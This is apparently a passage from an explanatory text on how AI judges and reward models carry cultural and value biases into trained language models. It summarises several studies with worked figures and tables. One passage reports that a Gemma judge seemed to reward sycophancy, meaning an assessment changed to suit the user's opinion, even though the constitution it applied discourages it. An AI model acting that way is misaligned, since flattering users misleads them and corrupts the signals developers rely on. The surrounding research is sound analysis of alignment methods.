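Researchers often use one model to judge whether another follows a constitution. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this with the 75 public principles to test whether training on ratings from a more representative group of people would bring a model closer to the American public's values. They chose 145 raters from an existing dataset by sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The lottery used quotas for age, education, religion and other characteristics that approximated the US population.

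They trained separate versions of Meta's Llama models on the preferences of three groups: this panel, all 1,394 raters, and 230 raters whom the dataset's creators had marked as representative of the United States. GPT-5.2 then wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total, and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principle. The model trained on the panel did best. GPT-5.2 ranked its answers above those of the model trained on all raters 62% of the time, and above those of the model trained on the representative American group 58% of the time.

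This may not reflect American values. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. It would be odd if the panel's preferences fit principles written by Americans better than an actual American sample's preferences did.

Repetition in training could be part of the reason. All the models received the same number of updates, so training repeated the panel's small dataset about 20 times, the American group's 12 times and the full dataset twice. Sana and colleagues checked for this by training the first two models for fewer steps, and the order stayed the same. GPT-5.2 may also have rewarded a general quality of the answers, such as clarity, that has little to do with the principles.

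Sana and colleagues checked the judge's reliability by having GPT-5.2 rank the answers to each question five times in a random order. The five rankings agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 for the choice of the best answer. But all five came from the same model, so they show only that it reads the principles fairly consistently, not whether Americans would read them the same way. The researchers leave human judging to future work.

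In this study, people supplied the training labels and a model only did the checking. The problem is worse when models do both. Suppose an AI judge labels the training data and interprets a principle about respect as mainly concerning the user's independence. The trained model learns to give advice that encourages independence. A second judge with the same interpretation will then rate the model's compliance as excellent, and will rate it higher the better it has learned the first judge's mistake.

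Using another company's model as the checker may not help much, because survey answers from several developers' models lean towards self-expression values, and the strong models in Clifford and colleagues' experiment interpreted principles in much the same way. An AI check can still catch a model that doesn't follow its constitution at all, or one that gets worse after an update. But members of the public have to do at least some of the checking to find out whether the model follows the principles as they meant them.

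### How 94% agreement can hide a consistent lean

The earlier example of 100 pairs showed how an overall score can hide disagreement on contested pairs. In a larger invented example, that disagreement also pushes the labels in one direction. Suppose a public writes a principle to choose the response that shows more respect for the family, and an AI judge uses it to label 10,000 pairs. In 1,500 contested pairs, one response defers more to the family and the other encourages more independence. The public would choose the deferential response in 900 of these pairs (60%), and the judge chooses it in 300 (20%).

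The number of labels that differ depends on which 300 pairs the judge chooses the deferential response in. It is 600 if all 300 are among the 900 pairs in which the public chooses that response, and 1,200 if none are. If the judge's and the public's choices are independent, the expected number is 1,500 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 840. The table assumes that the judge and the public agree on all 8,500 uncontested pairs.

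| The judge's 300 deferential choices | Labels that differ | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the public's | 600 | 94.0% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the public's | 840 | 91.6% | 44% |
| None match the public's | 1,200 | 88.0% | 20% |

Even in the worst case, the agreement shown in the column for all pairs is fairly high. Real judges would also make mistakes on uncontested pairs, which makes the lean harder to notice. If a judge matched the public on 90% of uncontested pairs and 60% of contested ones, overall agreement would be 85.5%. A judge with no lean that matched the public on 90% of all pairs would score only 4.5 points higher, and a developer could easily mistake the difference for noise.

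In the best case, in all 600 differences, the public wanted the deferential response and the judge chose the other one. A judge that made 600 random errors could also reach 94% agreement. If 300 of its errors went in each direction, it would choose the deferential response in 900 of the contested pairs, as often as the public did.

This suggests testing the judge on a small sample of contested pairs. In a random sample of 200 pairs, only about 30 would be contested, and in the best case about 12 labels would differ. In a sample of 200 contested pairs, the public would choose the deferential response about 120 times and the judge about 40 times, a gap too large to be noise. Finding the contested pairs is difficult. The judge may not recognize them, because the disagreement concerns values that it doesn't share, so people from at least two populations would have to label a larger set first.

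## Reward models, and what reaches the trained model

A judge's lean can affect users only if the reward model learns it from the judge's labels and the final model then learns it from the reward model. Either round of training can weaken or strengthen the lean, and can also introduce values that were never in the labels.

### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then train the result on preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the original model's values persist after this process.

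The study tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. A reward model can score any response, even a single word, so the researchers gave each model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score a long list of possible answers, and ranked the words by score. Half of the 54 prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Psychologists had already sorted the words into categories. Words of agency, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, while words of communion, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships with other people.

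The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On prompts about the worst thing the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. But even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma models, the averages were 5 and 0.

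The language models that the reward models are built on differ in the same way. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the same words, and found the difference even in the versions trained only to predict text, so it existed before any reward model training.

The ten reward models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. To rule out explanations such as size, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of small reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical labels and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 labels, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then stayed about the same. They also trained pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 labels from another dataset, and estimate that it takes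 roughly 100,000 labels or more to make up for the difference in starting model.

That seems manageable, since Bai and colleagues had about 318,000 comparisons in their original experiment. But a reward model that started from Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the Llama and Gemma models hadn't closed after 100,000 labels. The Llama–Gemma gap also remained large in two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 labels. That group's training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it might preserve the model's values too.

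The results don't support reading a preference for "freedom" as Western individualism or a preference for "love" as more collectivist. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, and the experiments didn't compare either with people from any country. The results on moral foundations don't form a Western pattern either. Llama's reward models ranked words about purity lower than Gemma's did, which looks Western, but they ranked words about authority higher, which doesn't. Both differences also went in the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may not reflect values at all.

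The experiments show that a reward model inherits values from the model it is trained from. Two developers could therefore use the same judge, principles and labels and still get reward models with different values. The starting model presumably matters most on subjects that few of the labels cover.

### Reward models and American opinion

*Reward Model Perspectives* found that seven open reward models best matched the poll answers of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the models had absorbed the values that the WEIRD acronym describes, since they should then match educated, well-off Americans best. Elle, the paper's author, had the models score every answer option for 493 questions from OpinionQA, the benchmark of American polls, then turned the scores into percentages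 and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The result for income is more secure than the one for education. When Elle compared how the seven models ranked the groups, the average correlation between models was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42 for education groups.

Both results may have a mundane explanation. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which best match groups whose members disagree with one another. An easy check is to see which groups a hypothetical model with exactly equal scores would match best. In any case, low-income Texans still live in a rich Western democracy, so the finding conflicts with the "educated" and "rich" parts of WEIRD but doesn't test the "Western" part.

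Starling, one of Elle's seven models, learned from labels written by GPT-4, so it gives some idea of what a reward model picks up from an AI judge. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) used it to rank countries in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They collected 554 questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum, such as which country has the best flag, and wrote an answer to each with a blank for the country. Starling scored every answer with each of 181 countries in the blank. The researchers reversed the order for unflattering questions, such as which country people never want to visit, and then averaged each country's rank over all the questions.

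About 20 of the countries in Starling's ranking also appear in Gallup polls that asked Americans how favorably they viewed each country. For these countries, the rank correlation between Starling's ranking and the polls was 0.93 in 2017 and 0.85 in 2023. Starling ranked Britain, Canada, Japan and France highest among them and North Korea lowest.

A correlation of 0.93 is very high, but it doesn't show that the ranking is specifically American. Germans or Brazilians would probably also put Canada far above North Korea, and Ryan and colleagues had no polls from those countries for comparison. Starling's full ranking of 181 countries also has some oddities, with Morocco first and Slovenia third. But the United States' second place is hard to explain without some American lean, and countries in central Africa and the Middle East tended to score badly.

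### How preference tuning changed the models

Ryan and colleagues also tested language models before and after training. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in the United States and six other countries had all answered. For each model, they calculated how much closer its answers were to American opinion than to each other country's. These are their figures for Meta's Llama 2 and for Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta tuned with human feedback:

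| Country | US lead in similarity, Llama 2 | US lead in similarity, Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Before tuning, the model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and tuning reversed this. Tuning didn't significantly change how much closer the model was to American opinion than to German or Australian opinion. The other tuned models, which had learned from GPT-4's labels, showed similar trends.

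This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Llama 2 Chat also went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before preference tuning. Meta never released the version between these two stages. Greater certainty after tuning could also explain some of the change. Llama 2 Chat learned from human labels, so a shift of this kind doesn't require an AI judge.

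More surprisingly, the Starling reward model's preferences among countries apparently didn't carry over to the language model that developers had trained with it, also called Starling. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again, this time by the probability the language model assigned to each completed answer. This ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with those of other models trained from the same base, Mistral 7B.

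Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because the training prompts rarely or never asked for opinions about countries. Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding the responses it writes during training. If no prompt leads it to compare Morocco with Chad, the reward model's rating of Morocco doesn't affect training, and the trained model's own rating stays the same.

This explanation is reasonable, but the test might also have missed a change. The probability of a sentence about Slovenia's flag depends on how often Slovenia appears in ordinary text, as well as on the model's preference for the flag. If the familiarity of the name matters more, the ranking would stay nearly the same even after the model's preferences had changed.

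### How much a small reward gap can do

There is a formula for what reinforcement learning would produce if it worked perfectly. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model, and the best possible compromise between reward and penalty is:

trained probability of a response = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β controls how strongly the reward counts against the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. (Many papers use β for the penalty instead, in which case the formula has 1/β.) Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out in a comparison of two responses:

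trained odds of A over B = base odds × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose β is 2 and the reward model scores an individualist response 0.5 points above a family-minded one. Training then multiplies the odds of the individualist response by exp(1), or about 2.72. If the base model writes the two responses equally often, the trained model writes the individualist one 73% of the time and the family-minded one 27%.

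By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model should learn a gap of 0.5 from a judge that prefers the individualist response with a probability of 62%. The lean therefore grows from 62% in the judge to 73% in the trained model. With β at 5, the same labels would produce a lean of 92%, so how hard a developer trains can matter as much as the size of the judge's lean.

The effect also depends on where the base model starts:

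| Share of individualist responses before training | Share after training (β = 2, gap = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

A response that the base model almost never writes stays rare after training unless the reward for it is very large. The base model's starting probabilities can therefore affect the trained model. If the developer also built the reward model from that base model, the values the reward model inherits can affect the trained model too.

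The formula assumes that training reaches the best compromise on every prompt. Real training uses a limited set of prompts, and its effects on other prompts depend on how the model generalizes. A reward model can therefore score some countries clearly higher than others without the trained model learning the same preference.

### Newer tests of what gets through

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions throughout training. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

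Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, and did so quickly. When a small Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the probability that it answered neutrally on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues trace this to GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's replies and tended to avoid taking positions. One model's values can evidently reach another through example answers, even without an AI judge.

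They then applied three preference-tuning methods to the same dataset, UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. PPO is the usual form of reinforcement learning with a reward model, DPO is direct preference optimization, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the base model. The table shows how much the probability of a supporting answer changed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
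|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for most of the table but not for climate change. SimPO's shift of 0.27 there is more than two thirds of the 0.38 that they treat as a large effect of fine-tuning. SimPO may have moved the model furthest because nothing in it keeps the model close to its starting point. With the same labels, DPO raised the probability of an opposing answer by 0.10 on immigration and climate change, and hardly changed support. It's therefore difficult to predict a trained model's values from the labels alone.

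The researchers found that the labels usually have little effect on values because the chosen and rejected responses in ordinary preference datasets express almost the same values. The labels mostly reward other qualities, such as clarity or detail. When the researchers built pairs whose responses took different positions, preference tuning changed the models' values.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether bias in the labels reaches the trained model. They asked models to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and varied only the person's name and pronouns. They switched some of the labels in the preference data so that the recommendation matching the gender stereotype won. They then trained reward models on datasets with different amounts of this bias, used each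 reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, and fine-tuned a language model on the responses it picked.

With ordinary reward models, the final model followed the stereotype more often when the labels contained more bias. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training, so biased labels can affect subjects that nobody labeled.

This result may differ from Starling's because every job prompt involved the choice that the labels were biased about, whereas Starling's training data probably contained few opinions about countries. Recommending a film is also similar to recommending a job. If an AI judge favors independence in family disputes, the trained model may well do the same in disputes at work, if family disputes come up often enough in training. However, the experiment used a deliberately added gender bias, and fine-tuning instead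 of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much of a real judge's cultural bias would reach the trained model.

Gaebler and colleagues also found a way to block most of the bias. They turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviors and built reward models whose only inputs were these scores (89 of them in these experiments). One item measures whether a response treats comparable people differently, but no item records which gender benefits. These reward models therefore have little information from which to learn the stereotype, and adding more bias to the labels hardly changed the final model's recommendations.

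The researchers also used the rubric to compare how three AI judges interpreted the same constitution. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each ranked responses with guidance from the constitution, and the researchers estimated how much weight each model's rankings gave to every behavior. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion. Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, Qwen's a weight near zero and GPT-OSS's a negative one. The estimates are uncertain because many of the behaviors overlap, but at least one judge seems to have rewarded a behavior that the constitution discourages, which would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model.

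### When all the candidates share the same values

A judge can only choose from the responses it receives. If they all express the same values, the label can't reflect any others, whichever judge is used.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each. For most requests, three of the responses varied along an axis of the cultural map, with one at each end (traditional and secular-rational, for example) and one in between. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

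In every country, people's choices averaged near the middle of both axes, with many individuals in each corner of the map. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses were on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both axes. Some of the spread among people is noise, because each person's score depends on a handful of choices. But noise can't explain why people averaged near the middle and the models didn't.

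Developers often create candidate responses by asking a model the same question several times. When the researchers collected sets of four responses this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Even a judge that perfectly represented a public that always wanted the traditional response could choose one in at most 15% of the sets. Its other labels would depend on differences unrelated to tradition.

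When Zhang, Milli and colleagues changed the prompt to ask a model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose sharply to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

They then tested whether this affects training. GPT-4o labeled the responses according to one pole of the map at a time, so that one dataset favored traditional values, another secular values and so on. The researchers trained Llama models on each dataset and had GPT-4o compare the results with the original models. With ordinary candidates, the trained models won about half of the comparisons, so they had apparently learned nothing about the values in question. This was true even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied candidates, the win rates were around 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged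 the results, these figures show how much of its preference reached the trained models, but not whether people with traditional values, for example, would like the results.

Even when the public has written the principles, replacing a Western-leaning judge with one that shares the public's values might change very little if the candidate responses are ordinary ones, because the model that wrote them has already narrowed the choice. More varied candidates would give the judge's values more influence, whether those values match the public's or are skewed. The choice of judge therefore matters most to developers who deliberately vary their candidates.

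The same team used varied candidate responses to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can find the pairs people disagree on, where an AI judge most needs testing. None of the five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

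### Attempts to retrain reward models

The easiest fix would be to specify in the prompt whose preferences the reward model should use. *Reward Model Perspectives* tested three such prompts: a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question about the person with its answer. The effect sizes were very small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively), and the reward models often matched the group better without the prompt. Cultural prompting works better on language models that write answers, perhaps because they have learned to follow instructions, while reward models like these have only learned to score text.

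Another approach is to train reward models to recognize what suits each culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, first built a benchmark for this called CARB. It has 8,576 test items on ten cultures. In each item, the reward model must pick the one appropriate response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model they tested, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. Questions about values, drawn from the World Values Survey, were the hardest, and questions about safety were the easiest.

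When the researchers trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, the reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on tests of cultural knowledge and appropriateness. Scores on an older benchmark of general ability, translated into many languages, explained less than 10%. But CARB mostly tests knowledge. Models wrote its correct answers using accurate reference material about the culture, and its wrong answers using material about the wrong culture. A reward model could score well by recognizing what is typical of Japan without giving Japanese preferences any weight in an ordinary conversation.

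Many reward models also seemed to rely on superficial cues. The researchers changed the cultural content of some responses, and in others only removed the name of the culture, reworded the text or switched its language. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the other edits, so a language model could learn to earn high scores from them by mentioning a country's name.

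To correct this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained models that judge in words, instead of just outputting a score, to write out criteria for the culture in question before choosing a response. During training, a model earned a point for the right choice, lost one for the wrong choice, and got extra credit if its criteria had made the right choice more likely. The results on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items were:

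| Starting model | CARB score before | CARB score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4 | 84.3 |

Most of this improvement may come from the training data. A rival method using the same 7B model scored 75.5 when the researchers retrained it comparably, which leaves only about three of the 16 points for the new method. Either way, a small model with the right training can beat one more than 30 times its size on these questions, so a lack of cultural knowledge seems fixable.

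Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, worked with actual preferences. They had ratings of chatbot responses by people in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and wanted a separate reward model for each country that wouldn't go to extremes. They started from a general reward model and compared its scores with the choices of each country's raters. Their method drops most of the pairs on which the two agree, since these contain nothing distinctive, and gives each remaining pair a weight:

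weight = exp((score of the raters' choice − score of the other response) / T), up to a maximum of 1

The scores come from the general model, and T is a setting close to 1. With T at 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the response the raters rejected half a point higher than the one they preferred, but only 0.05 if it scores it three points higher. The country's reward model therefore learns mainly from mild disagreements between the raters and the general model.

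The gains in accuracy were modest. The table shows how often two reward models agreed with the raters, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the general reward model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary training on the country's ratings | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Some countries had just over 20 raters, and the researchers kept about 15% of each country's raters for testing. The accuracy for a small country could depend on three or four people, so a gain of one percentage point doesn't mean much. All the conversations were in English, which is a particular problem for Chile, Mexico and Israel.

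The method did better on GlobalOpinionQA, where similarity to national opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. But this result covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, and Australia's score fell slightly. Oh and colleagues left out two countries where the method had done worse than its rivals in the main test, and one that the benchmark doesn't include. They also didn't compare the method with ordinary training on the same ratings, so the gain may not come from the weighting.

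A bigger concern is that when a country's raters disagreed with the general OpenAssistant model about a pair, the best version of the method matched the raters' choice only 29% of the time, hardly more than ordinary training did (27%). Training only on the disagreements, without the weights, raised this to 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47%. Oh and colleagues don't regard a high score on these pairs as a goal, because a strong disagreement may come from a careless rater or an extreme opinion. But it may also come from a real difference in values. If a public wrote its own principles because it disagreed strongly with the general model, this method would give the least weight to the labels that mattered most to that public.
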